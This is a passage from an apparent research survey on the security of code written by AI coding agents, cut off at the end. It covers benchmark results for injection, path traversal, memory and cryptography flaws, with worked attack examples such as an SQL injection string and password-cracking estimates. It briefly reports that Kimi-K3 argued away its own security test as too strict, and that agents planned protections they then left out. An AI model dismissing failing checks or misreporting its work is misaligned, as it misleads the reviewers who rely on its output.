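| Family | Vulnerabilities | Functional | Functional and secure | Vulnerable among working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 77.5% | 34.3% | 55.8% |
| Path and file handling | 24 | 89.4% | 24.3% | 72.8% |
| Injection | 40 | 86.4% | 23.9% | 72.3% |
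| Deserialisation | 7 | 96.8% | 19.0% | 80.3% |
| Access control | 24 | 91.7% | 18.3% | 80.1% |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | 85.4% | 14.6% | 82.9% |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 89.7% | 2.4% | 97.3% |
| Information exposure | 8 | 88.2% | 0.7% | 99.2% |

Deserialisation means turning stored or transmitted data back into a program's objects, which is dangerous if the data can determine what kind of object is created. In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server fetch something the attacker couldn't reach directly. Information exposure covers code that reveals data it should keep private.

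Wu and colleagues do not include a cryptography family. They drew most of their weaknesses from MITRE's 2025 list of the 25 most dangerous, and none of the 24 they used concerns weak algorithms, password hashing or hard-coded keys. Authentication appears only in two cases of a missing login, within the access-control family. Of the three studies, only Blain and Noiseux's gives a rate for generated cryptography.

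The percentages are less precise than they look. The 0.7% for information exposure is one success in 144 attempts, but those attempts cover only eight vulnerabilities, each given to six agents in three sizes. Within the memory family, the functional-and-secure rate was 61.1% for code that uses memory after releasing it (three vulnerabilities) and 13.9% for the general category of buffer errors (two vulnerabilities). Rates within the injection family also vary widely, from 34.7% for operating-system commands to 4.9% for code injection, in which outside text runs as part of the program.

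Programming language also complicates the comparison. Of the 24 memory vulnerabilities, 21 are in C or C++, while none of the 40 injection vulnerabilities is. One access control vulnerability is in C. The published totals therefore don't show whether the agents did better on memory vulnerabilities because of the kind of weakness or because of something about the C projects in the benchmark.

Giving an agent more to write had no consistent effect on security. GPT-5.6 Sol produced code that was both functional and secure in 20.0% of cases when it filled in functions and 30.7% when it rebuilt larger parts of a project, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate fell from 22.7% to 16.0%. Three models improved and three got worse, although Wu and colleagues describe the rate as flat or rising for all six. Even Claude Fable 5 avoided a vulnerability at all three task sizes in only 18 of the 150 cases. A secure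 answer to one request is therefore weak evidence that the agent will protect the same feature when asked for it differently.

### Why the rankings of memory code differ

Memory code is the second most flawed category in Blain and Noiseux's study and the least flawed family in LSCBench, but the rates are closer than the rankings suggest. Blain and Noiseux flagged 67% of memory-allocation programs, and 56% of the working solutions to memory tasks in LSCBench were vulnerable. The rankings differ largely because input handling has a much higher rate in LSCBench, at 72–73% for injection and for path and file handling, compared with 56% of input-handling programs in Blain and Noiseux's study.

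Blain and Noiseux's solver counts a missing overflow check as a flaw even if the program would never receive enough data to trigger it, while Wu and colleagues' tests send an attack through the program's normal interface and check the result. The tests require more evidence of a memory flaw, but they also catch input-handling flaws that have no recognisable pattern in the code.

The tasks also differ. Blain and Noiseux's prompts repeatedly asked for code that calculates how much memory to reserve, whereas only four of LSCBench's 24 memory vulnerabilities are integer overflows. In those four, 63% of working solutions were vulnerable, close to the 67% in the earlier study. The other 20 mostly involve reading or writing outside a buffer, following a null pointer or using memory after releasing it. Those mistakes can crash a program during ordinary testing, so an agent that compiles and runs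 its code can detect them, unlike a model that only answers one prompt.

The models are also a generation or more apart. Detector, task and model all changed at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Rerunning Blain and Noiseux's 500 prompts on the newer agents would help separate their effects.

### Local checks and unstated policies

Wu and colleagues attribute their ranking to what an agent needs to know to write the defence. Memory safety usually depends on a local check that is part of careful coding. The lowest-ranked flaw families depend on an unstated policy, such as which data a response may reveal or which addresses a server may contact. In their view, agents write secure code as a by-product of writing good code and rarely consider how someone might attack it after deployment.

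Three of the examples fit this explanation well. In one, agents had to write code for libheif, a library for reading image files, that follows references from one image to another. A malformed file may contain no references, and the instructions didn't say how to handle that case. Five of the six agents handled it safely. Qwen3.8-Max, for instance, wrote a loop that stops when the list is empty, without discussing the danger. GPT-5.6 Sol took the first reference without checking that there was one, and its program crashed on every malformed file.

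LocalAI, a program for running AI models, downloads files from an address that the user provides. If the address starts with "file://", the server reads from its own disk. The original developers fixed this by checking that the file was inside the folder for models. Nothing in the function indicates which files an untrusted user may read, and none of the six agents added that check, so a user could obtain the server's system files.

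The third example is a password in syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. Syft includes its own settings in its reports, which users often publish. Agents had to define two settings, one of them the password for a signing key. All six copied the way neighbouring settings were defined, so the password appeared in the reports. Claude Fable 5 checked that the settings were showing up in the output and treated this as correct. The surrounding code made the mistake more likely, because its convention was safe for every value except a secret.

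The explanation works less well in the middle of the ranking. A parameterised query is a textbook local check, yet the agents' functional-and-secure rate for SQL injection was only 19.4%. The rate was 19.8% for records reached through a user-controlled key, such as another customer's invoice number, and 20.4% for incorrect authorization, both of which depend on a policy. If the distinction between local checks and policies accounted for most of the difference, SQL injection should have had a much higher rate than the other two. Deserialisation also has a local defence, but in one Java task where the agent just had to choose the safe version of a parser, only two of the six agents did so.

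How the cases were selected may explain some of this. Wu and colleagues favoured public vulnerabilities whose fixes touched more files and lines, so their SQL injection cases are probably harder than a search box with one query. The models may also have copied flawed code. The security experts examined 20 failed attempts per model and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. An agent that does this will repeat a local mistake as readily as it leaves out a policy the original code lacked.

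Wu and colleagues also formed the families themselves and offered the explanation after seeing the results. A better test would put the missing rule into the request, for example "users may only read files in the models folder", and measure whether the flaw disappears. Their experiment with a general security reminder is a partial substitute.

### What security reminders achieve

Adding a reminder to a prompt takes little effort, and all three groups of researchers tried some form of security guidance. Its effect ranged from almost no change to a near doubling of the functional-and-secure rate.

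Blain and Noiseux repeated their preliminary experiment, this time instructing the models to follow good security practice and guard against integer overflow. The share of flagged programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, or ten fewer programs out of 250. Authentication and cryptography improved a little. Memory allocation hardly changed, even though the instructions specifically mentioned integer overflow. Mistral Large improved most, with six fewer flagged programs out of 50 (12 percentage points), while Llama 3.3 had one more.

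Zhao and colleagues included a simple security reminder in every SusVibes run, so the results can't show the reminder's effect. Claude 4 Sonnet's functional-and-secure rate of 11.8% is for an agent told to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. When they also told it which CWE each task involved, the rate rose to 15.1%, or about six more tasks out of 186. When they instead gave it a list of CWEs and asked it to choose the relevant ones first, the rate was 14.5%, but the share of working solutions dropped from 57.0% to 50.0%. The agent chose about seven CWEs per task, although usually only one was correct, and it still often missed the correct one.

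Wu and colleagues tested four models with one sentence asking that the code meet its functional requirements "while also being secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities", and got much better results.

| Model | Functional and secure, no reminder | Functional and secure, with reminder | Change in functional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points |
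| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points |

With the reminder sentence, 47% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions were vulnerable, down from 72%. This suggests that the model could write many of the missing defences but didn't unless asked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely improved, so a reminder that helps one model may not help another.

The gains also differed by family. With the reminder, the three models that improved reached about 50% for deserialisation, path handling and memory safety, while information exposure and server-side request forgery stayed near the bottom. This supports part of the local-check explanation. A general request for security can prompt a model to choose a safer parser, but it doesn't specify which files or data are private. Deserialisation ranked low without the reminder and improved a lot with it, so its low rate probably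 reflected a defence that the models could write but left out.

Kabanov's rerun, which tested models of similar age, was less encouraging. A one-line reminder to follow best security practices added only 1–8 percentage points, according to Checkmarx. The wording may matter, since Wu and colleagues made a more demanding request for code without plausible vulnerabilities. But the tasks and models also differed, and none of the researchers compared the two wordings on the same tasks.

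More expensive measures did better in Kabanov's tests. When an agent first wrote a threat model, a list of ways someone might attack the feature, the functional-and-secure rate reached 43–49%. A security review after coding raised it to 47–56%. Checkmarx puts the cost of both steps together at about 2.5 times that of writing the code alone, while Express Computer reports four to five times. In a small test, setting a model to its highest reasoning effort did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions, so longer thinking without a specific security task seems a poor substitute for either step.

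### Why agents leave defences out

Lack of knowledge is only part of the explanation. Blain and Noiseux asked models to review the security of 89 programs that the models had written and that had proved flaws. The models identified 70 of them (79%) as vulnerable. This suggests that models can often recognise their own mistakes, although the experiment included no safe programs, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in tests for *SoK*, their review of research on secure code generation. Models that understood security principles better also wrote more secure code, but they often failed to apply principles they could recognise.

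An agent's trajectory, the record of its reasoning, commands and edits, can show where it fails to write secure code. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared trajectories from GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on SusVibes tasks for which both had written working code. It examined whether each model planned for a security risk, wrote a defence against it and tested that defence, counting only behaviour that addressed the task's actual vulnerability. The smaller model, whose code was less secure, was less than half as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to plan or test for the right risk.

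Wang and colleagues checked whether these differences correlated with differences in security on the same task. The correlation was 0.65 for writing a defence, 0.50 for planning and 0.19 for testing, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The first is unsurprising because the security tests measure more or less the same thing. The correlation for planning is more informative because planning happens before the code exists. The weak correlation for testing suggests that agents that considered the risk early gained more than those that checked for it later, though correlations can't establish the cause.

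LSCBench similarly found that secure and vulnerable solutions by the same model usually took about as many steps. Claude Fable 5 used the fewest steps of any model and had the highest rate of solutions that were both functional and secure. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents mostly determine whether code is secure as they write it, without a separate phase of security work.

In one example, Kimi-K3 tested its code thoroughly but still missed a vulnerability. The task was to write a service that imports settings from an uploaded archive. Kimi-K3 wrote its own tests, found that the service would report a corrupt archive as a successful import, fixed this, and expanded its tests to 33 checks, all of which passed. But none used a malicious archive, and the parser it had chosen would create any object named in the uploaded file. The hidden tests used this to create files on the server. In other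 tasks, Kimi-K3 noticed a security problem during its own tests and then argued that the test was too strict.

In several failures that Kabanov examined, the agent named the exact protection in its threat model but delivered code without it. A reviewer who sees a sensible security plan in an agent's log therefore still needs to check that the code follows it.

Wang and colleagues tried to change this behaviour by training the smaller model on examples of security planning and testing as well as secure code. On a benchmark in which agents build web backends from scratch, its functional-and-secure rate rose from 18.5% to 32.2%. Training on a similar number of examples without planning and testing raised it to only 24.1%, which is evidence that the planning and testing examples themselves helped. On features in existing repositories, however, neither kind of training beat the original model's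 13.3%. A further round, in which the model learned from a copy of itself that had received hints about each vulnerability, raised the rate to 15.3%.

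## Input handling: injection, scripts and file paths

Language models usually avoid SQL injection in short pieces of code but usually fail to prevent cross-site scripting and log injection. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) and its later editions all found this pattern. The three flaws arise in similar ways, so the difference probably comes from the knowledge needed to prevent each one or from the examples in the models' training data.

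### How data becomes an instruction

An interpreter, such as a database, browser or command shell, reads text and acts on it. Programs often send an interpreter text that combines the developer's instructions with data from a user. If the data contains characters with a special meaning, the interpreter may treat part of it as an instruction.

One of Veracode's tasks asks for the missing lines of a Python function that fetches a user's record from a database. A model could complete it by joining the user's text to the query:

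```python
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = '" + user_id + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

If someone enters `' OR '1'='1` as the ID, the database receives this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The attacker's first quotation mark closes the ID, leaving it empty. Because 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every row, and the program returns everybody's records. A parameterised query prevents this:

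```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = ?", (user_id,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder for a value. The database works out the structure of the query without the user's text, then searches for a user whose ID is literally `' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody. This defence works wherever the text came from. But a placeholder can only stand for a value, not a column name. If customers can choose which column to sort by, the program has to compare their choice with a list of permitted names.

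Shell command injection works in much the same way. A semicolon in a file name can end one command and start another. The usual defence is to run the program without a shell and pass it the file name as a separate argument.

Cross-site scripting targets the browser of someone visiting a site. Suppose a shop's results page repeats the customer's search term. An attacker can send a victim a link whose search term contains a script. If the shop inserts the term into the page unchanged, the victim's browser runs the script as part of the shop's page, and the script can then act in the victim's account.

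To prevent this, the program encodes the text, for example by replacing `<` with `&lt;`, which the browser displays as a bracket rather than reading as the start of a tag. The right encoding depends on where the text will appear, since browsers apply different rules to the body of a page, a link address and a block of script. Encoding everything as a precaution also causes errors. If two parts of a program both encode "Smith & Sons", customers see `Smith &amp; Sons`.

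Log injection (CWE-117) lets an attacker add false entries to a program's log. For example, a login page might log the username from each failed attempt. If an attacker enters a username that contains a line break followed by `Login succeeded: admin`, the log shows a login that never happened. This can mislead an investigator or a monitoring tool, but it usually does less harm than the other flaws because the attacker doesn't gain access to anything. The program can prevent it by removing line breaks from the username before logging it.

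Path traversal works because the operating system treats ".." in a file path as the folder above. Deleting "../" from the path is a poor defence, because deleting it from "....//" leaves "../" behind. It is safer to work out the full path, then check that the file is inside the permitted folder, which requires the developer to know which folder that is.

### Veracode's test series

Veracode sells tools that scan code for flaws, so it benefits from evidence that AI-written code needs scanning. It also uses its own scanner to determine which answers pass. But the company has described its method in detail and kept the same design, so the series is useful for comparing weaknesses.

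The test consists of 80 tasks, five for each combination of four weaknesses and four programming languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python). For each task, Veracode replaced part of a function with a comment describing what the missing code should do. The model receives this code and an instruction to complete it, with no mention of security. The scanner then checks the answer for the weakness the task targets.

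The first edition, in July 2025, covered more than 100 models. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) raised the total to over 150, and Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) followed in July. Veracode (2026) released more results in October. The table gives pass rates, so the vulnerability rate is 100% minus the pass rate.

| Edition | SQL injection (CWE-89) | Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | Cross-site scripting (CWE-80) | Log injection (CWE-117) | Headline average |
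|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 80% | 86% | 14% | 12% | 55% |
| Spring 2026 | 82% | 86% | 15% | 13% | 55% |
| July 2026 | 83% | 87% | 15% | 12% | 56% |
| October 2026 | 84% | 87% | 18% | 13% | 62% |

The headline average depends heavily on which weaknesses are tested. In 2025, a test of only SQL injection and cryptography would have given an average of about 83%, while a test of only cross-site scripting and log injection would have given about 13%. A test made up entirely of risky tasks also can't establish how much of all AI-generated code is vulnerable, although Veracode wrote in its spring update that nearly half contains known vulnerabilities. Veracode's later press release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), included the caveat that the company had tested models on their own, without the tools, safeguards and human review that may surround them in practice.

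Veracode tested only whether the code compiled and passed the scan, not whether it worked. In a small subset that the company checked by hand, code was extremely rarely secure just because it failed to do the task.

It also left out path manipulation, the broader category that includes path traversal, because a model can't determine which paths are legitimate in a particular application. The series therefore gives no pass rate for file paths, which were about as prone to flaws as injection in LSCBench.

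### Progress between 2025 and 2026

In October 2026, Veracode announced the first meaningful improvement since the series began, with the average rising from 56% to 62%. It named cross-site scripting as the main reason, but the published rate for that weakness rose by only three percentage points, and the rates for the other three weaknesses barely changed.

The figures probably differ because they cover different sets of models. The 62% is the average for the 18 models in the October test. Even if all 18 had passed every SQL injection and cryptography task, they would have needed to pass about 24% of the remaining tasks to reach that average, but the published rates for those tasks are 18% and 13%. The rates by weakness therefore can't describe the 18 models alone. They probably include many older models, in which case they understate how well the newest ones do.

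Scores for individual models give a better idea of the trend. In October 2025, Veracode updated its first report with a list of 20 models released since April, and their scores average 57%. The corresponding average a year later was 62%, a modest gain. The top score barely changed, going from 72% for GPT-5 Mini in the October 2025 list to 73% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol. Veracode described the 73% as a record and gave the previous high as 68%, despite the 72% in its own list.

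More companies now produce models with relatively high scores. In October 2025, four of the 20 models scored above 60%, all from OpenAI. A year later, ten of the 18 did, from six companies. The lowest score was 44%, so a developer's choice of model still matters.

### What reasoning models changed

The first large improvement in the series came from reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. In October 2025, GPT-5 scored 70% and GPT-5 Mini 72%, while GPT-5-chat, which doesn't reason this way, scored 52%. Veracode suggested that the intermediate steps work like an internal code review, in which the model can detect an unsafe line before it answers.

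Part of this improvement must have come from cross-site scripting and log injection, the two weaknesses that models handle worst. Perfect scores on SQL injection and cryptography alone would have given GPT-5 Mini only 50% overall. To reach 72%, it must have passed at least 44% of the tasks for the other two, more than three times the average for all models in the first report.

But reasoning doesn't always help. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o4 Mini scored 59%, the same as the non-reasoning GPT-4.1. Veracode also found no meaningful difference between GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5.1 and 5.2. By July 2026, according to Veracode, reasoning models averaged 56% and other models 51%, a much smaller gap than between GPT-5 and GPT-5-chat.

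Training may explain some of the GPT-5 models' lead. Veracode noted that OpenAI had tested them on hacking challenges, and guessed that it had also trained them on security tasks or examples of sound security reasoning. If so, the benefit came partly from what the models had learned to look for, and longer reasoning alone would help less. Outsiders cannot check this without details of the training.

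### Why SQL injection is easier to avoid

A model can guard against SQL injection by using parameterised queries every time. They are correct whether a value comes from an untrusted user or from the program itself, so the model doesn't need to know the source. In most cases, a model can also choose a modern cryptographic algorithm over an outdated one without knowing where the data comes from.

To prevent cross-site scripting and log injection, the model has to work out which variables contain text from outside the application, according to Veracode. Veracode's tasks show only one function, and the answer may depend on code elsewhere. Models often sanitized a variable only when its name suggested outside input, such as "username", perhaps because they had seen developers sanitize variables with that name in other programs. The low pass rates therefore partly reflect missing information, and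 a coding agent that can search the whole project might do better.

This explanation fits cross-site scripting better than log injection. A developer who encodes everything may damage text that another function has already encoded, so it helps to know how the text has already been processed. But removing line breaks from every log entry rarely does any harm, and a model could do it without knowing where the text came from. The log injection failures more likely come from the training data. If few developers clean their log entries, a model trained on their code has few examples to imitate.

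The results for Java also suggest that models repeat patterns that are common in their training data. Java's overall pass rate in the first report was 28.5%, compared with 55–62% for the other languages. Veracode found that many models did worse in Java even on SQL injection, although Java has parameterised queries too. It suspects that the models learned from old Java code, some of it written before SQL injection was widely known. The company hasn't tested this, but it would explain why models write unsafe queries even when a safe method is available.

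Veracode has changed its account of cross-site scripting. In spring 2026 it wrote that preventing the flaw requires following data through a program, which pattern matching can't do. In October it called cross-site scripting the easiest of the vulnerabilities to fix through pattern recognition. Both statements may be partly true, because the task varies. The danger is visible in a few lines when a function receives a search term and puts it straight into a page, but not when the text first passes through a database and several other functions.

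Protection can also come from the framework rather than the model. Many web frameworks encode text automatically when a developer uses their page templates. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked two coding agents to build the same web application, including search and file uploads, in two different repositories. They ran 33 exploit tests on the finished code and concluded that the overall scores mostly reflected the framework.

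### When improper input validation comes first

*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) found that improper input validation (CWE-20) was the models' most frequent weakness, which is surprising if models have learned to handle database input safely. The researchers gave five models ten unfinished web programs in each of four languages. Each model completed every program ten times, for a total of 2,000 answers. The researchers scanned the answers with CodeQL, the data-flow tool, and counted any weakness it reported.

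The share of answers with at least one weakness ranged from 40% for GPT-5 in Go to 90% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in JavaScript. CWE-20 accounted for 44.3% of the weaknesses found in JavaScript answers and 42.7% of those found in Java answers.

The alert behind these figures is also much broader than its name suggests, because CodeQL raised it when a program passed outside data to a function in an external library. In one Java example, o4-mini wrote a query to remove an email address from a mailing list. The query used a placeholder and the code supplied the address separately, which is the standard defence against SQL injection. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues marked the line that supplies the address as vulnerable. They marked a similar line in a JavaScript login function, where GPT-4.1 had also used a parameterised query.

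Neither line allows SQL injection. The programs could perhaps have checked the email address's format, but omitting that check is a much smaller problem. The first author checked every answer by hand for false alarms, yet these two examples remained. It is unclear how many of the other CWE-20 alerts are similar, so the high rates for Java and JavaScript may be considerably exaggerated.

The alerts for specific flaws match Veracode's results more closely. In Python, cross-site scripting made up 18.1% of the weaknesses and SQL injection made up 7.2%. In JavaScript, SQL injection made up 3.1%.

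One of the cross-site scripting tasks shows that missing information can't be the whole explanation. The task was to write a page that greets a visitor by the name in the web address. In the Python version, o4-mini returned "Hello" followed by the name, without encoding it. The source of the text and the place where it would appear were both visible within three lines, so the model had the information it needed to see that the name should be encoded.

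In this study, path traversal, which Veracode didn't test, made up 16.8% of the weaknesses in Python and 33.2% in Go. In one Go program, DeepSeek R1 added the name of an uploaded file to the path of the uploads folder without checking the result. The Go figure is less certain than the others because CodeQL missed some weaknesses in that language, and the researchers added a script that searched the code for suspicious patterns.

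### What happens when models try to fix it

Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues then tried four ways of making the code safer. They showed the model an insecure answer and told it not to write similar code, gave it a list of security practices, or had it write its own security instructions first. They also fine-tuned four of the models, training them further on a small set of secure programs. The table gives the reduction in weaknesses, weighted by severity, as a range across the models.

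| Method | Reduction in severity |
|---|---|
| Insecure example | 9–34% |
| List of security practices | 40–50% |
| Model's own security instructions | 53–69% |
| Fine-tuning | 76–83% |

The insecure example may have worked poorly because models tend to imitate the code they are given. Fine-tuning looks much better, but the training examples were secure solutions to the same ten programs used in the test, so the models may have learned those answers without becoming better at securing other code.

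SQL injection disappeared in most of these comparisons, as expected for a flaw with a simple, well-known fix. Path traversal was harder to remove. Even after fine-tuning on the test programs, GPT-4.1 produced only 62% fewer cases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash produced 87% fewer.

The prompting methods reduced CWE-20 alerts by at most half, and sometimes increased them. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to validate input correctly. Another reason is probably that the alert is broad, since a program that passes user input to a library can still trigger it after the model has made the code safe. The new alerts often came from code that the models had added to clean the input.

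Some of the added code created a real risk. Models often checked user input with regular expressions, which are patterns that describe acceptable text. A badly designed pattern can take so long to process certain text that an attacker can tie up the server by sending such text (CWE-1333). All five models introduced this weakness in at least some of their attempts to make the programs safer.

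## Cryptography, password storage and secrets

In Veracode's tests, models did better on cryptography than on any other weakness, passing 87% of the time in October 2026. The cryptography test mainly checks whether a model picks a sound algorithm. A program that encrypts data or stores passwords also needs unpredictable keys, correct settings and a safe place for its secrets. Other tests that cover several kinds of cryptographic mistake have flagged 25% to 70% of generated programs, and tests that check more of these requirements tend to find more mistakes.

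### What an attacker gains from each mistake

Encryption can fail because a program uses a broken algorithm or an unsafe mode (CWE-327). The standard cipher AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, and the mode determines how the program handles multiple blocks. In electronic codebook (ECB) mode, the program encrypts each block separately with the same key, so identical blocks of data become identical blocks of ciphertext. Suppose a shop uses ECB mode to encrypt each customer's discount level as one block. A thief who copies the database can't read the levels but can see which customers have the same one. If the thief is also a customer and knows his own level, he can identify everyone else who has it.

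With the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, attackers can make two different files that have the same hash. Since a digital signature usually covers only the hash, an attacker could persuade a company to sign a harmless file and then attach the signature to a malicious file with the same hash.

Predictable randomness (CWE-330) lets an attacker work out a value that should be secret. An ordinary random number generator calculates all its output from a starting number called a seed. That is fine for shuffling songs, but suppose a shop uses one to create the links in its password-reset emails, with the current time in seconds as the seed. An attacker can request a reset for someone else's account, note the minute, calculate the 60 possible links and try them all. A cryptographic generator prevents this because its seed comes from events that outsiders can't observe or guess.

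A key or password in the source code (CWE-798) is available to anyone who can read the code, including former employees and anyone who steals a copy. Deleting the line later doesn't help much, because the repository keeps old versions. Someone who finds an encryption key can decrypt the data. If the key signs login tokens, they can create a token in the administrator's name, which the program will accept even if it checks signatures correctly.

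The fourth mistake is to store passwords with a hash function that is too quick to compute (CWE-916). In Python, the unsafe and safe versions look much alike:

```python
stored = hashlib.sha256(password.encode()).hexdigest()   # too quick
stored = PasswordHasher().hash(password)                 # Argon2id
```

The first line uses a modern hash function that nobody has broken. Its only fault is that it is too fast, which lets a thief guess passwords quickly on his own computer, where the shop can't limit his attempts.

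### How long a stolen password lasts

Specialised password hashes such as bcrypt and Argon2id are slow by design. Specops, which sells password-security software, measured the effect on a system with RTX 5090 gaming graphics cards. The system made about 221 billion guesses per second against SHA-256 and 490 against Argon2id, according to CyberInsider's *Argon2 algorithm dramatically slows password cracking by high end GPUs*. It probably had eight cards, since another Specops table gives 27.7 billion SHA-256 guesses per second for a single card.

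An eight-character password made of upper- and lower-case letters has 52 possibilities for each character, or 52⁸ ≈ 53.5 trillion in total. Dividing that by the number of guesses per second gives the time needed to try them all.

| Password hash | Guesses per second | Time to try every password |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 221 billion | 4 minutes |
| bcrypt, cost 10 | about 79,000 | 21 years |
| Argon2id | 490 | 3,457 years |

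On average, an attacker finds the password in half that time. The bcrypt row is an estimate for eight cards, based on a post in the forum for hashcat, a popular password-cracking program. Hashcat's published benchmarks show an RTX 5090 making about 300,000 bcrypt guesses per second, but they use a cost setting of 5, and each step up doubles the work. *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds* (maxdha, 2025) reports about 9,900 guesses per second for each of two cards at cost 10. A program that uses bcrypt can therefore still be many times weaker than it should be if its cost setting is too low. The same is true of Argon2id, whose speed also depends on its settings.

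An attacker doesn't need expensive equipment to crack passwords. In a Specops benchmark reported in Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers*, a gaming card beat two data-centre chips on every hash function tested.

These times apply to random passwords, and many people choose common ones. At 490 guesses per second, an attacker can try a list of a million common passwords in 34 minutes, so even Argon2id won't protect someone who uses "password1". It still helps protect the other customers. If each password has its own salt, the attacker has to start again for each person, and running the list against 100,000 customers would take more than six years, compared with less than a second with SHA-256.

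### Shares of the flaws in generated Java

Cryptography accounts for a substantial part of the security flaws that scanners find in ordinary generated code. In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) gave five models the same 4,442 Java tasks and checked the resulting code with SonarQube, a scanner sold by their employer, Sonar. The counts for the two categories below are calculated from their published percentages and totals.

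| Model | All vulnerabilities | Cryptography misconfiguration | Hard-coded credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 141 | 35 (25%) | 20 (14%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 116 | 27 (23%) | 12 (10%) |
| GPT-4o | 112 | 22 (20%) | 20 (18%) |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 123 | 28 (23%) | 29 (24%) |
| OpenCoder-8B | 67 | 15 (22%) | 20 (30%) |

The percentages are shares of each model's flaws, not vulnerability rates, so they don't mean that 20–25% of the models' cryptographic code was flawed. For example, SonarQube found 20 hard-coded credentials in OpenCoder-8B's code and 20 in Claude Sonnet 4's. OpenCoder-8B's share in the last column is twice as high only because it had fewer flaws of other kinds.

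Dividing by the number of tasks doesn't give a useful rate either. Claude Sonnet 4's 35 cryptography flaws amount to fewer than one per 100 programs, but the tasks were general programming problems, and a program that doesn't use cryptography, such as one that sorts a list, can't have a cryptography flaw.

Sabra and colleagues suggest that models write passwords into code because a password looks like any other piece of text, and because the training data contains the same mistake. They attribute the cryptography flaws to old examples that use weak algorithms. Both explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test them.

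### Misuse of cryptographic libraries

Developers rarely write encryption algorithms themselves. They call a library, and most mistakes are in how they call it. *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models* (Mousavi et al., 2024) is an early study of how language models call these libraries. About 70% of the programs ChatGPT wrote for the study misused the API (the set of functions a library offers to other programs), and for some tasks all of them did.

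That result comes from a model that is now old, but other researchers have reused the tasks. Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, gave them to GPT-5.5 and the older Llama 3.3 70B. Nine of the 12 task types involve cryptography, such as encrypting text or deriving a key from a password, and three involve secure connections. The researchers worded each task in three ways and requested 30 programs for each wording. They discarded programs that didn't compile or didn't use the required library functions, then checked the rest by hand and with CryptoGuard, a specialised scanner.

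GPT-5.5 misused the library in 36.6% of valid programs and Llama in 58.5%. GPT-5.5's rate is about half of ChatGPT's in 2024, which suggests progress, though different people judged the programs in each case. GPT-5.5 also ran with its reasoning turned off, so it may do better in normal use.

The results behind the averages varied greatly by task. Neither model made a detectable mistake with digital signatures or public-key encryption, but every valid program that Llama wrote for ordinary encryption, key derivation or message authentication had at least one such mistake. GPT-5.5 did worst on key derivation, key storage and secure connections.

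Java's standard library may explain some of Llama's failures. If code specifies "AES" without a mode, the library defaults to ECB, which is unsafe. To derive a key from a password, a program needs an unpredictable salt, enough repetitions to slow down guessing, and a password that isn't stored in the source code. The task descriptions didn't specify such details, and Lu and colleagues think this is why models often missed one.

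The test format probably raised the rates too. The instructions required a complete program in a single class, with a main function to test it. Such a program needs a password, and hardcoding one is the easiest way to make it run. A developer might replace that password before using the code, but it still counted as a misuse in the test.

Lu and colleagues also tried adding various kinds of help to the prompt. The table shows the share of valid programs that still contained a misuse.

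| Added to the prompt | GPT-5.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.6% | 58.5% |
| An instruction to write secure, modern code | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| Relevant examples of secure code | 10.5% | 21.4% |
| Relevant descriptions of common misuses | 0.0% | 29.5% |

GPT-5.5 made none of the 13 types of misuse that the researchers checked for, but the descriptions in its prompt covered all of them. The result therefore shows only that the model could avoid these mistakes when the prompt named them. Llama did better when it had code to imitate. To reduce such errors, a company could add approved examples and a list of known mistakes to its prompts, although neither would help with mistakes missing from the list.

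Members of the same group looked at how models represent these mistakes internally. For Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026), in *Many Repairs, One Direction*, the starting point was 48,000 pairs of programs that differed in a single cryptographic choice. Some of these choices show how little separates a safe program from an unsafe one:

| Choice | Unsafe version | Safe version |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | Fixed in the code | Random |
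| Salt for deriving a key | Constant | Random |
| Repetitions when deriving a key | 100 | 100,000 |
| RSA key length | 1,024 bits | 2,048 bits |
| Hash function | SHA-1 | SHA-256 |

The researchers ran both programs in each pair through a model and recorded the difference in its internal activity. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity between these differences averaged 0.61–0.69 for the same mistake in two programming languages and 0.10–0.13 for different mistakes in the same language. The five small models tested therefore seem to represent a mistake such as a constant salt in much the same way in Java and Python. Adding one shared "repair" direction to a model's activity as it wrote code increased the share of secure choices by 5 to 15 percentage points without changing the prompt.

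### IOActive's rates for cryptography

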